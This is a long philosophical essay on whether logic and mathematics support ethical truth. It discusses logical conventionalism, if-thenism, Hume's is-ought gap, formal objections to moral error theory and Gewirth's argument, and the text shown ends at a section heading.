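We can know that "All bachelors are unmarried" is true without surveying bachelors, but it is a poor precedent for ethical truth because it is true only by virtue of what people mean by "bachelor". If mathematics and logic consist entirely of truths like this, a sceptic about ethics can concede the first four of the five steps and still resist the conclusion. The sceptic only has to replace the refuted principle with a more careful one, that observation could establish any truth about the world and all other truths are by-products of language. Ethical truths, as realists conceive of them, would fit neither category. On the realist view, a person who thinks it permissible to torture people for fun is wrong about torture rather than about the meaning of a word.

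### The positivists' division

In 1748 David Hume distinguished relations of ideas, such as those in geometry, which people can discover just by thinking, from matters of fact, which they can learn only from experience. In the 1920s and 1930s the logical positivists, a movement centred on a circle of philosophers and scientists in Vienna, explained why thinking is enough in mathematics and logic. They held that the truths of these subjects follow from the meanings of words. A. J. Ayer, a young Oxford philosopher who had attended some of the circle's meetings, spread its views in the bestselling *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). On Ayer's account of arithmetic, as Schroeder (2017) explains, each whole number after 1 is by definition its predecessor plus 1, and every correct sum follows from these definitions. For example:

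2 + 2 = 2 + (1 + 1) = (2 + 1) + 1 = 3 + 1 = 4

All but one of these steps use only the definitions of 2, 3 and 4. The exception, moving the brackets, requires a further rule about "+", which a positivist can count as part of what "+" means.

Ayer did not think ethical claims are true by definition. Someone can say without contradiction that an action is wrong although most people approve of it, so "right" cannot mean "generally approved of". For the same reason, "right" cannot mean "producing the most happiness". Intuitionists, who think people know basic ethical truths by a kind of direct insight, agreed with Ayer on this and inferred that ethical truths are of a special kind. Ayer objected that people's intuitions conflict and that nobody can offer a test to decide between them. He concluded that ethical claims state nothing beyond any facts they include. On his view, telling someone "You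 acted wrongly in stealing that money" is stating that they stole it, in a tone of horror.

Intuitionists could once point to mathematics as another field in which people know substantial truths by insight. In a passage that Franklin quotes, Peter Singer argued that the positivists' account explains why 1 + 1 = 2 is self-evident without any special intuition, so that ethical intuition "lost its only analogue". Franklin replies that this philosophy of mathematics has had hardly any adherents since Frege and Russell found it untenable over a century ago. He exaggerates, since by the middle of the twentieth century most science-minded schools of philosophy accepted such a view of logic, and often of mathematics too, as Jared Warren recounts in *Logical Conventionalism*. The physicist Sean Carroll separates mathematics from ethics in much the same way in *Science, Morality, Possible Worlds, Scientism,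 and Ways of Knowing*, a post on the blog Preposterous Universe. He writes that 1 + 1 = 2 "can't help but be true, once the terms are understood", while a moral claim is a judgement, rather like a claim about which ice cream is best.

Ayer's case against ethical truth also relied on the verification principle, that "a synthetic proposition is significant only if it is empirically verifiable". (A synthetic proposition is one that is not true or false by meaning alone.) The standard objection is that the principle does not meet its own standard. No experiment could verify it, and it does not seem to be true by definition, since people who reject it understand the word "significant". Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, answered that such principles are proposals about what language to use in science. Proposals are neither true nor false, so they do not have to be verifiable.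 But a proposal cannot show that intuitionists are mistaken. It is only an invitation to adopt a language in which they could not state their view, and whether they ought to accept it seems to be the kind of question that Ayer thought had no true answer.

Singer's point survives this objection, because it requires only the positivists' account of mathematics and not the verification principle.

### Deriving logic from conventions

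Quine (1936) argued in *Truth by Convention* that definitions only transfer truth from one sentence to another. If Kilimanjaro is more than 5,000 metres high, the definition of "kilometre" makes it true that Kilimanjaro is more than 5 kilometres high, but the first claim had to be true already. Even "A kilometre is a thousand metres" just abbreviates "A thousand metres is a thousand metres", which is a truth of logic. So definitions could at most show that mathematical truths are abbreviated truths of logic, and the truth of logic would have to come from somewhere else.

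The conventionalist's answer is that people give words such as "if" and "every" their meanings by declaring certain sentences true. Since there are infinitely many logical truths, nobody could declare them one at a time, and the declarations would have to be general. Here is a simplified version of one that Quine considered:

C. For any sentences x and y, if x is true and "If x, then y" is true, then y is true.

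Suppose that A is true and that "If A, then B" is also true. We want to use C to show that B is true:

1. If A is true and "If A, then B" is true, then B is true. (This is C, applied to A and B.)
2. A is true and "If A, then B" is true.
3. So B is true.

The step from 1 and 2 to 3 takes us from an if-sentence and its first half to its second half, which is the kind of step that C was supposed to justify. We could apply C again, to lines 1 and 2, but that would give us a longer if-sentence and another step of the same kind, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll's 1895 story about a tortoise has the same structure. Getting line 1 from C also requires a rule for "any". As Quine put it, "logic is needed for inferring logic from the conventions".

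Quine noticed another problem, which bears more directly on ethics. We can declare sentences true in any subject. In physics, we could declare "Nothing is later than itself" true, go on to declare the rest of physics true, and revise our declarations whenever an experiment conflicted with them. So the possibility of setting up mathematics this way does not distinguish it from physics. Someone could also set up a moral code this way, but nobody would think that this settled a moral question.

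A conventionalist can reply that people follow conventions before they state them, just as they speak grammatically before anyone writes a grammar. Quine conceded that this fits what people do. But it is hard to distinguish following an unstated convention from simply finding certain sentences obvious, and he worried that "convention" would then become "an idle label".

### Warren's revival

Warren's *Shadows of Syntax* (2020), the fullest recent defence of conventionalism, starts from unstated rules. For example, English speakers infer "A and B" from the sentences A and B, and infer either sentence from "A and B". Warren holds that the meaning of "and" consists entirely in following such rules. On this view, the rules cannot fail to meet an independent standard, because there is none, so they are automatically valid, as is whatever follows from them. Quine's regress does not arise, because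 speakers make these inferences without deriving them from a statement of the rules.

If whatever rules people follow are valid, though, some very bad rules would be valid too. Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk" in 1960 to make this point. Its rules let us infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B", so we can get from "2 + 2 = 4" to "Saul Kripke is Plato" in two steps. Most philosophers who think that rules fix the meanings of logical words have responded by restricting which rules can do so, but Warren does not. He argues that people who really followed the tonk rules would speak a language in which every sentence is true. Their sentences would not mean what ours mean, and they could not use them to describe anything.

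Michael Dummett's objection is harder to answer. We can derive "B and A" from "A and B" by the basic rules, so that inference is also valid. But the fact that it follows from the basic rules seems to be a logical fact that no convention established. Warren replies that anyone disposed to follow the basic rules is thereby indirectly following the derived ones, so there is no extra fact to explain. This is easy to accept for "and", but less easy when the shortest derivation of a result has more steps than anyone could take, because the fact that the result follows from the rules then goes beyond anything speakers do.

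Critics have also long objected that conventions are about words and logical truths are not. They say our habits may explain why the sentence "Either snow is white or it isn't" is true, but not why snow is white or isn't. Warren answers that explaining the first need not explain the second, and that there are no logical facts in the world for the sentence to describe. In *Warren's Conventionalism*, a teaching handout, Theodore Sider doubts that conventionalists can be satisfied with this answer, since explaining why snow is white or isn't seems to be part of what they set out to do.

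Sider also points out that Warren's account of meaning might be true even if conventionalism is false. Perhaps logical truths do not depend on us, and our words pick up whichever meanings make our rules valid. Conventions would then settle which truths we express without creating any. If English speakers had used "seven" as a name for the number eight, "Seven is prime" would have been false, but 7 would still have been prime. Warren similarly says that if we had followed different logical rules, some sentences would have had different truth values, but the laws we now express would still have held. He explains this by saying that we project our own rules onto every situation we describe, while a realist would say that the laws never depended on our rules. Since both views imply that the laws would still have held, such cases give us no reason to prefer the conventionalist's explanation.

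### Infinitely many numbers

Mathematics poses a further difficulty for conventionalists. The standard axioms of arithmetic include that 0 is a number, that every number has a successor, that different numbers have different successors, and that 0 is not a successor. Together they imply that there are infinitely many numbers. "All bachelors are unmarried" would be true even if there were no bachelors, but the axioms cannot be true unless there are numbers. It is hard to see how people could bring infinitely many things into existence by adopting a way of talking.

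According to Sider, Warren answers that any expression that obeys the usual inference rules for "there is" is a way of saying that something exists, and that there can be several nonequivalent expressions of this kind. On this view, the rules of arithmetic make "There are numbers" true in the only sense it has. Rules alone would not make "There are dragons" true, because the meaning of "dragon" depends partly on its connections to what people see. This will not satisfy a philosopher who thinks that "exists" means the same thing for numbers as for dragons.

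The other difficulty comes from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent rules for arithmetic that a computer could apply leave some sentences undecided. If our rules alone make arithmetical sentences true, the undecided ones seem to be neither true nor false. Warren responds by allowing rules that no computer could apply, such as the rule for inferring "Every number is F" from the infinitely many premises "0 is F", "1 is F", "2 is F" and so on. Together with the usual rules, this one settles every question of arithmetic.

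Douglas Blue rejects this strategy in *Infinite inference and mathematical conventionalism* (2025). The obvious objection is that no computer program can sort all the sentences of arithmetic into true and false, so a person who could use the rule wherever it applies would have powers that no computer has. Warren replies that we need neither such powers nor infinitely long proofs, only the ability to make some infinite inferences. But then it is unclear why the inferences we can make should be enough to settle every question.

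Field (2022), in *Conventionalism about mathematics and logic*, questions whether conventionalism is a distinct position. Fictionalists like Field, who regard mathematics as a useful story, deny that any one mathematical theory is uniquely correct. So do Platonists who think that every consistent theory describes some mathematical objects. Conventionalists deny this too, and it is not obvious how their view differs from the other two. If conventionalism turned out to be the same as this Platonist view, mathematics would have a subject matter after all, and ethical intuitionists could again appeal to mathematics as an analogue of ethics.

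### Only if the axioms are true

Another way to reduce what mathematics requires us to believe is to treat its theorems as conditional. Whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees depends on which geometry one has in mind, as does the truth of the parallel postulate. If-thenists extend this answer to all of mathematics. They hold that asserting a theorem is only asserting that it follows from certain axioms, which one can do without believing the axioms or believing in numbers.

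If mathematical truths were only conditional, ethics could easily have truths of the same kind. Even an error theorist can agree, for example, that utilitarianism implies one ought to break a promise whenever doing so would produce more happiness. Quine made a similar point in 1936 about sociology and Greek mythology. We can work out what follows from the myths without supposing that Zeus exists, but it would be just a verbal trick to call the results truths about the gods.

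The "if" in if-thenism cannot just be that of standard logic, which makes an if-sentence true whenever its first half is false. The same problem arises for the predictions of a false physical theory. If there are no numbers, the axioms of arithmetic are false, so "If the axioms are true, there is a largest prime" is true. In Carroll's podcast episode *Justin Clarke-Doane on Mathematics, Morality, Objectivity, and Reality*, Clarke-Doane explains that an if-thenist must therefore mean that the theorem follows logically from the axioms. So the if-thenist needs there to be facts about what follows from what.

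*Mathematics Is Physics* (2015) reports a brief version of this objection by the philosopher Tim Maudlin. The essay, written by a physicist, equates truth in a mathematical theory with being a theorem of it. Maudlin objects that to decide what counts as a theorem, we must already accept, for instance, that if A is true and B is true, then "A and B" is true. He concludes that it is hard to avoid some form of Platonism, if only about the basic ideas of logic.

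### The physicist and the endless search

Carroll's exchange with Clarke-Doane develops the problem further. In *Reality Realism*, Carroll maintains that only the physical world is real. In his view, "2 + 2 = 4" summarises facts such as that anyone who has two apples and gets two more has four. For mathematics that doesn't help to describe the physical world, he adopts a form of if-thenism.

In *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (2024), Clarke-Doane argues that this makes logic conditional too. A theory is consistent if nobody could derive a contradiction from it, however many steps they took. Gödel showed how to assign a number to every possible proof, which turns the claim that a theory T is consistent into a claim of arithmetic: no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from T. The argument then uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

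1. Suppose that T is consistent, that it includes enough arithmetic, and that a computer could list its axioms. By Gödel's theorem, T does not prove that T is consistent.
2. So we can add "T is inconsistent" to T without producing a contradiction. If a contradiction did result, T would prove that T is consistent.
3. If we add "T is consistent" instead, we get a rival theory.
4. According to if-thenism, mathematical claims hold only relative to axioms. T is consistent relative to one of these theories and inconsistent relative to the other, and there is no further question about which is right.

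Now let T be a physical theory, stated with its mathematics. An inconsistent theory implies everything, including every possible experimental result. Newton's theory implies one deflection of starlight. If it had implied every possible deflection, Eddington's photographs could not have counted against it. Carroll can treat the derivation of that one deflection as a physical fact, since physicists have written it down. But the fact that nobody could derive a different one, in any number of steps, is not about anything on paper. Clarke-Doane concludes that if theories are only conditionally consistent, then experiments only conditionally confirm them.

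Carroll replies that scientists need a model of the theory, meaning a structure that fits its axioms, that accurately represents part of the world, and that consistency is not what matters to them. The theory that includes "T is inconsistent" also has models, but in these models additional "numbers" come after all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on), and the "proof" of 0 = 1 has infinitely many steps. Carroll claims only that such a model's notion of finiteness is not the one we need for describing our world, not that it is wrong about what "finite" means. Carroll also holds that "reality is consistent, essentially by construction".

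Clarke-Doane asks what that last remark could mean. If it means that no true theory of reality implies a contradiction, then Carroll is using an unconditional notion of consistency, and we can apply the same notion to any other theory.

The argument is clearest for a computer that checks every proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops only if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. We expect it to run for ever. According to the theory that includes "Arithmetic is inconsistent", it stops after some peculiar number of minutes. The question is whether there is a fact about what it would do. Carroll expects that such a machine would never find a contradiction, but he thinks the question is now about physics, and "physical reality is going to do what it's going to do". Clarke-Doane answers by stipulating that nobody ever builds the machine. The question is then what the machine would do if it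 were built, so nothing that happens in the actual world settles it.

Carroll could deny that there is any fact about a machine that never runs. *Reality Realism* contains the beginnings of such a view. Imagine a kind of addition that starts again from zero at some enormous number N, as a clock does at 12. If the universe contains fewer than N things, this addition and the ordinary kind fit the physical world equally well, and Carroll thinks there is no truth about which gives the right answer for sums that go beyond N. Clarke-Doane asks why Carroll would then expect nobody to find a contradiction in arithmetic, if not because arithmetic is consistent. Carroll could reply that nobody has found one yet, which is a fair reason to expect none soon but does not explain why there has been none. Denying such facts also requires new definitions of "proof" and "theory", since the usual ones allow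 proofs of any finite length, including those too long for the universe to hold. Clarke-Doane regards finding such definitions as a central open problem for logic and physics.

Hilary Putnam and Peter Koellner have pressed a similar challenge against conventionalists. If arithmetic is a matter of convention, and claims about consistency are claims of arithmetic, then what follows from our conventions seems to be a matter of convention too. Warren (2015), in *Conventionalism, consistency, and consistency sentences*, replies by considering Gödel's coding in nonstandard models of arithmetic, which contain additional "numbers". People who counted these as numbers could accept the sentence "Some number codes a proof of 0 = 1" without disagreeing with us about any actual proof, because they would mean something different by "number". This reply seems to work only if which proofs there are does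 not depend on anyone's conventions.

A few people are willing to give up even these facts. Clarke-Doane says in the podcast that the set theorist Joel David Hamkins has at least entertained the idea that questions of consistency are like the question of whether the parallel postulate is true. Most philosophers don't go that far, because if-thenism is a view about what follows from axioms, and someone who gives up these facts can no longer say without qualification what follows from any axioms.

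If we keep these facts, we can state them without numbers by using Field's basic notion of logical possibility. Clarke-Doane sees little gain in this, since no experiment or observation directly shows that a theory is logically possible, just as none directly shows that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. In either form, people could not make these facts true by convention. We can choose our axioms and rules, but we cannot make an inconsistent theory consistent by agreeing to call it consistent. These facts are few, and a person could accept them and still be an if-thenist about geometry and most of set theory. They concern only what follows from rules, which is very different from what anyone ought to do, but the sceptic's more careful principle does not allow for them.

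## Can an ethical truth follow from logic and mathematics alone?

Suppose there are mathematical and logical truths, and that they are not true by convention. Their most ambitious use would be to derive an ethical truth from them, so that "Torturing people for fun is wrong" became a theorem.

Colin McGinn's *Logic and Morality* comes close to the view that ethical truths can follow from logic alone. McGinn holds that "moral reasoning just is logical reasoning", applied to questions of value, and that "Pain is bad" and "Everything is identical to itself" are both self-evident and could both serve as axioms. But people can reason logically from ethical axioms without getting the axioms from logic. A logical truth stays true when we replace its ordinary words with others of the same grammatical kind. "If pain is bad, pain is bad" stays true when we replace "bad" with "green", but "Pain is bad"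 becomes false, so it is not a logical truth.

### From "is" to "ought"

In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume complained that moral writers make claims about God or human affairs using "is" and then suddenly switch to "ought". He wanted them to explain how an "ought" could be deduced from an "is", which seemed to him "altogether inconceivable". The corresponding thesis, now called Hume's law, is that no valid argument has purely descriptive premises and a normative conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true, as a matter of logic, whenever its premises are.

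If Hume's law is right, no ethical claim follows from mathematical truths, because they contain no "ought". There could still be ethical truths, and facts could still bear on them. The fact that a woman is drowning may well be the reason you ought to save her. But to deduce that you ought to save her, you need another premise, such as that people ought to save the drowning when they can.

In a looser sense of "follow", ethical truths might follow from mathematics quite easily. If torturing people for fun is necessarily wrong, then it is impossible for 7 to be prime without such torture being wrong. Williamson (2021), in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, goes further and adopts a theory on which two sentences express the same state of affairs if they necessarily have the same truth value. In that case, the fact that such torture is wrong is the same fact as 7 being prime, which Williamson calls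 "strange, but true". This does not give a sceptic the proof they would need, because we would have to know that such torture is necessarily wrong before we could identify the two facts.

### Prior's New Zealanders

In 1960, the year of "tonk", Arthur Prior also published a puzzle about Hume's law. Prior was a New Zealander, which may explain the example. The first of two arguments goes:

1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
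2. So either tea-drinking is common in England, or else all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

The second goes:

1. Tea-drinking is not common in England.
2. Either tea-drinking is common in England, or else all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
3. So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Both arguments are valid, because "A or B" is true whenever A is, and if "A or B" is true and A is false, B must be true. If "A or B" is normative, the first argument has a descriptive premise and a normative conclusion. If it isn't, the second argument has only descriptive premises and a plainly normative conclusion. So one of the two arguments breaks Hume's law, however we classify "A or B".

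The second argument does not show that New Zealanders ought to be shot, since its first premise is false. If tea-drinking were uncommon in England, the either-or sentence would be true only if New Zealanders ought to be shot. But Hume's law is about validity, and a valid argument can have false premises, so the law needs repair.

One could try putting mixed sentences in a class of their own, neither descriptive nor normative, as Greg Restall and Gillian Russell did in *Barriers to Consequence* (2010), which proved a version of Hume's law. Peter Vranas objected that the either-or sentence is equivalent to "If tea-drinking is not common in England, all New Zealanders ought to be shot". That conditional is the kind of claim someone would have to add to a fact about tea to reach a verdict about New Zealanders, so it ought to count as normative.

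### Hedgehogs and ideal worlds

Charles Pigden argued in 1989 that Hume's law is one case of a general principle, that the conclusion of a valid argument contains only what is already in the premises. By the same principle, "conclusions concerning hedgehogs cannot be logically derived from hedgehog-free premises". Prior's first argument seems to be an exception, because New Zealanders appear only in the conclusion. Pigden (2025) explains the answer in a review of Russell's 2023 book *Barriers to Entailment*. The first argument remains valid if we replace "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs", so the moral phrase contributes nothing to the inference. The revised principle is that a term missing from the premises can appear in the conclusion only if it contributes nothing to the inference in this way. The second argument does depend on its moral phrase, but that phrase was already in the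 premises.

Pigden's principle gives an argument that ethics is not part of arithmetic. Suppose someone proved from the axioms of arithmetic that lying is wrong. The word "wrong" does not appear in the axioms, so replacing it with "not wrong" throughout the proof would give an equally valid proof that lying is not wrong. Arithmetic would then be inconsistent. Adding set theory to number-free facts about people yields no new ethical conclusions either, because Field proved that standard set theory is conservative.

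The replacement test works only for ordinary words, since replacing a logical word such as "not" or "every" can make a valid argument invalid. Deontic logic treats "ought" as a logical word, much as other logics treat "necessarily", so Pigden has to deny that deontic logic is really logic. Gerhard Schurz accepts deontic logic and proves a parallel result. If "ought" appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, we can replace whatever is said to be obligatory and the argument stays valid. In Prior's first argument, for example, we could write that New Zealanders ought to be "praised pampered and preserved" instead.

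Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, also allows "ought" to be a logical word, but she classifies sentences by what could make them false rather than by the words in them. In standard deontic logic, something ought to be the case if it is the case in every ideal world, meaning every possible world where things are as they should be. Russell calls a sentence normative if it could go from true to false when we change which worlds count as ideal but keep all the ordinary facts fixed. "Tea-drinking is common in England" would stay true under any such change, but "All New Zealanders ought to be shot", if it were true, could become false.

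Russell then proves that descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion only if, given the premises, the conclusion would be true whichever worlds were ideal. Suppose that the premises and the conclusion are true, but that some change in which worlds are ideal would make the conclusion false. The premises would still be true after the change because they are descriptive. So the premises can be true while the conclusion is false, which means the argument is invalid.

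Prior's first argument falls under the "unless" clause. As long as tea-drinking is common in England, the either-or sentence is true no matter what is ideal. The second argument is no exception, because its premises are normative when taken together. Both can be true only if New Zealanders are shot in every ideal world, so a change in which worlds are ideal could make one of them false.

The "unless" clause also handles a puzzle that George Mavrodes raised in 1964. Many philosophers accept that people ought to do only what they can do. If so, "Ann cannot be in two places at once" entails "It is not the case that Ann ought to be in two places at once". The conclusion is normative by Russell's definition. But ideal worlds are possible worlds, so changing which worlds are ideal could not make the conclusion false while the premise is true.

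Russell argues that the clause does not exist only to save Hume's law, since less controversial barriers need it too. In general, nobody can deduce claims about what "I" am like from impersonal facts. David Lewis imagined two gods who know every impersonal fact, including that one god lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither can tell which of the two it is. Yet if all gods live on mountains, each can conclude "If I am a god, I live on a mountain". Similarly, claims about the past and present do not generally entail claims about the future, but whatever is necessarily always true will be true tomorrow. Pigden concludes that Hume's law does not show that ethical claims are not factual, just as the barrier between past and future does not show that claims about the future cannot be true.

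The theorem implies that no normative claim follows from logical truths alone. Whatever follows from them is itself a logical truth, so it holds whichever worlds are ideal and is not normative in Russell's sense. For example, "Lying is wrong or it is not wrong" contains the word "wrong" but is not normative. This result assumes that logic leaves open which worlds are ideal. Most people would accept that, but a philosopher who thinks reason alone settles some moral questions might not.

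Russell's logic requires at least one ideal world, and something is permissible if it is the case in at least one ideal world. It is therefore a logical truth in this system that something is permissible, for example that it either rains or doesn't. This truth is not normative by Russell's definition, but an error theorist who thinks that nothing is permissible would have to reject it.

### If nothing is wrong, is everything permitted?

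Some critics argue that ordinary logic therefore refutes the error theory. Streumer and Wodak (2021), in *Why formal objections to the error theory fail*, set out the objection before answering it:

1. According to the error theory, "Lying is impermissible" is false.
2. By the law of excluded middle, lying is either impermissible or not impermissible. So lying is not impermissible.
3. Every action is either permissible or impermissible. So lying is permissible.
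4. But "Lying is permissible" ascribes a moral property to lying, so according to the error theory it is false.

The principle in the third line is known as duality. Williamson uses the same argument against Jonas Olson, whose error theory covers permissibility as well as wrongness. If "Torturing for fun is always impermissible" is false, torturing for fun is sometimes permissible, and Olson cannot accept that either. Williamson argues that comparing "wrong" to "haunted" does not help, because if there are no ghosts, "not haunted" is true of every house. Olson could avoid this conclusion by holding that moral words have no meaning, but error theorists think that people make meaningful mistakes about morality.

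If the objection succeeded, anyone who accepted the usual logic of "not" and "permissible" would have to accept some moral truth. But the objection would not show which one, because a morality that forbids lying and a morality that forbids nothing both satisfy duality.

Some error theorists avoid this conclusion by giving up excluded middle for moral claims. They compare "Lying is impermissible" to "The present king of France is bald", which many philosophers consider neither true nor false because there is no such king. Streumer and Wodak instead compare it to "Barack Obama has supernatural powers". Obama exists but the powers don't, so that sentence is false and its negation is true.

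Streumer and Wodak give up duality instead. They point out that some communities used to classify things as spiritually pure or impure. Suppose a member of such a community insists that every house is one or the other. We say that a particular house is not spiritually impure, because there is no such thing as spiritual impurity. The believer replies that we have just admitted the house is pure, but clearly we haven't. The principle that every house is pure or impure only looks like a matter of logic to people who already believe in purity. Streumer and Wodak think the same is true of duality, which they regard as a very general moral claim. On this view, "impermissible" means more than "not permissible", much as "immortal" means more than "not mortal", since a table is neither mortal nor immortal.

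Tiefensee and Wheeler, in *Why formal objections to the error theory are sound*, reply that duality is only a symptom of the problem. "Obligatory" and "permissible" mean different things, and we normally explain a difference in meaning by describing when one word applies and the other does not, but error theorists think that neither ever applies. Dropping duality from the usual account is not enough. Suppose that an act is obligatory if someone does it in every morally good world. If there are no morally good worlds, every act trivially meets this condition, so everything is obligatory. Streumer and Wodak (2023), in *Do formal objections to the error theory overgeneralize?*, argue that principles such as duality are much more contentious than their opponents assume. Error theorists still need an account of what moral words mean, but so far the objection shows only that nobody has produced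 a satisfactory one, not that it is impossible to do so.

Joaquin (2023), in *On the Alleged Error of Formal Objections to Normative Error Theory*, argues that whether these objections succeed depends on which logic the two sides use. If both use classical logic and define "impermissible" as "not permissible", the error theory is inconsistent. In a logic with gaps, a claim can be neither true nor false, so the step in the objection that uses excluded middle can fail. In a logic with gluts, a claim can be both true and false, and a contradiction does not imply everything else, so deriving one does not automatically refute a theory. Joaquin borrows an example from Graham Priest, in which one law forbids women to vote and another gives every property owner the right to vote. A woman who owns property is then both permitted and not permitted to vote.

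Joaquin is right that the logic matters, but in the classical case the conclusion depends mostly on how "impermissible" is defined. Classical logic guarantees that lying is either permissible or not permissible. It guarantees that lying is either permissible or impermissible only if "impermissible" means "not permissible", which Streumer and Wodak dispute.

Hamer (2026), in *Permissibility and Justifying Reasons in the Formal Objection to Moral Error Theory*, keeps duality but distinguishes two senses of "permissible". When people say it is permissible to kill in self-defence, they usually mean that a moral reason justifies something that would otherwise be wrong. When they say it is permissible to pour some coffee, they may mean only that there is no moral reason against it. Error theorists can accept that everything is permissible in this weaker sense. Hamer compares this to calling the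 universe godless, which does not ascribe a supernatural property to it.

Hamer's distinction seems to resolve the dispute for most error theorists. If "permissible" means only "not wrong", then denying that lying is wrong commits a person to its being permissible, but not to any moral fact. If it means more than that, the permissibility of lying does not follow by logic alone. Error theorists who, like Olson, count every claim of permissibility as a claim about moral reasons cannot use this distinction without changing their view. Ronald Dworkin's broader claim, that denying all wrongness is already taking a moral position, does not depend on duality but on what it takes for a moral claim to be true.

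### Morality from consistency

Other philosophers start from what a person must accept or will to be consistent. Immanuel Kant held that we should act only on principles that we could will everyone to follow. For example, someone might borrow money on a false promise to repay it. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the trick would stop working. So the borrower cannot consistently want to use the trick and also want everyone to use it.

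A borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan doesn't want everyone to do the same. A plan to deceive a lender while most other people stay honest may be wicked, but it is not inconsistent. It becomes inconsistent only for someone who already accepts that they should act on principles everyone could follow, which looks like a moral requirement. Christine Korsgaard has tried to fill this gap by arguing that reasons are public, so that my reasons necessarily have some force for you. But someone who thinks their own hunger gives nobody else a reason to do anything does not obviously contradict themselves either.

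Alan Gewirth's argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) is easier to check, because Gewirth set it out in explicit steps. Each is something that any agent supposedly has to accept. In outline:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose at all.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must hold that I have a right to freedom and well-being.
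6. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so I must accept that every agent has this right.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, translated the argument into a formal language and had a computer check it. The computer verified their version, but only after they had added premises that Gewirth had not stated. The most important one, used to get from step 4 to step 5, is that if an agent regards something as necessarily good, and that thing is possible, then it ought to be the case. From this they derive that I ought to have freedom and well-being, then that it ought to be possible for me to have them, and then that nobody ought to interfere with them. They define having a right to something as others being obliged not to interfere with it, so step 5 follows.

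The added premise contains a substantial "ought". In steps 2 to 4, "good" means good from my point of view, but this "ought" is not relative to anyone's point of view, and it leads to an obligation on other people. Alasdair MacIntyre objected to Gewirth that needing something is different from having a right to it. If two people are stranded in a desert with enough water for one, each needs the water to pursue any purpose and must think it good to have, but it doesn't follow that either ought to hand it over to the other.

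Gewirth replied to critics that the right in step 5 is only prudential, because it rests on the agent's own needs, and that it becomes moral at step 6, when the agent has to extend it to others. Bauhn notes that much of the criticism has targeted this move from prudential to moral rights. If a prudential right means only that others should leave me alone from the point of view of my interests, then step 6 shows only that others should leave you alone from the point of view of yours. I can agree with that and still have no reason to leave you alone, just as a chess player can agree that, from her opponent's point of view, she should overlook the threat to her queen, and still have no reason to overlook it. If a prudential right means more than this, so that others have a reason to leave me alone regardless of what they want, step 6 is fairly plausible. But then step 5 already introduces a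 categorical reason, which my needs do not entail.

*If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* defends Gewirth, contending that MacIntyre and Bernard Williams, among others, misrepresented his argument. On any reading, though, the steps describe what agents must accept, so even a sound version would show only that every agent is committed to believing in these rights, not that the rights exist. An agent who refused to believe in them would be inconsistent. To call that a mistake, we also need the claim that people ought to be consistent, and whether logic supplies that claim is a separate question.

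## Are mathematical beliefs better supported than moral beliefs?

If no ethical truth follows from logic and mathematics alone, ethical beliefs need support of their own. Many people think mathematical beliefs have much better support. Mathematicians prove their results and come to agree about them, while moral philosophers have argued for centuries without settling on a basic principle. Scientists also use mathematics to explain what they observe, but never seem to use ethics this way. If these differences are as large as they look, a person can consistently accept mathematical truths and reject ethical ones.

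### What a proof establishes

James Rachels remarked that mathematics has proofs, but that we have no similarly familiar way to access moral facts. Clarke-Doane replied in 2014 that a proof only shows that a theorem follows from certain axioms, and that moral claims can be proved in this sense too. Suppose our axioms are that it is wrong to hurt animals for fun and that baiting bears is hurting animals for fun. It follows that baiting bears is wrong. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject an axiom, just as in geometry.

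Clarke-Doane's *Proof and Agreement in Mathematics* describes two old ideals of proof. A "Platonic" proof shows why a claim must be true. An "Aristotelian" proof is one that a computer could check without using the meanings of the symbols. Aristotelian proofs are good at ending disagreements about what follows from what, but they don't settle which axioms are right. A computer could check both the deduction about bears and a deduction from axioms that recommend bear-baiting.

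Rachels may also have meant that the axioms of mathematics are self-evident, so deducing a theorem from them shows that it is true, whereas no moral principles seem to be self-evident. But Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1907 that the axioms of mathematics are often more doubtful than the theorems. Clarke-Doane's example is the axiom of Replacement, which is part of standard set theory. Roughly, if we replace each member of a set with something according to a rule, the replacements also form a set.

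One reason to want the axiom of Replacement is that it guarantees the existence of the ordinal number ω + ω. Ordinal numbers are like positions in a queue that can be infinitely long. After 0, 1, 2 and all the other whole numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and after all of those comes ω + ω. Most people who understand the claim that ω + ω exists believe it. But the other standard axioms do not guarantee it, at least as set theorists usually define ordinals. With Replacement, we can start from the set of whole numbers and replace 0 with ω, 1 with ω + 1 and so on. The replacements form a set, and ω + ω is the first position after all of them.

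Replacement has stranger consequences too. Start with the smallest infinite size, the size of the set of whole numbers. Then take the first infinite size that has that many infinite sizes below it, then the first that has *that* many below it, and so on for ever. Replacement implies that there is something larger than every size in this sequence, which hardly anyone would call obvious. Clarke-Doane concludes that mathematicians accept the axiom because of plausible results such as the existence of ω + ω, much as physicists accept a law because it predicts what they observe.

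Moral philosophers often work in a similar way. They look for principles that fit their judgements about cases, and revise the principles or the judgements until the two agree, a method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. In *Ethics and observation* (1977), Gilbert Harman gives the example of the principle that if either one person or five people must die, we should always choose the death of the one. This fits the case of a doctor who can save either one badly injured patient or five others, where saving the five seems right. But it also implies that a doctor whose five patients each need a different organ should cut up a healthy person, who is in hospital for tests, to save them. Almost everyone disagrees, so the principle needs revising.

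In this method, proof can show that Replacement yields both ω + ω and the enormous sets, but it cannot show whether having ω + ω is worth accepting the enormous sets.

### Experts who doubt the axioms

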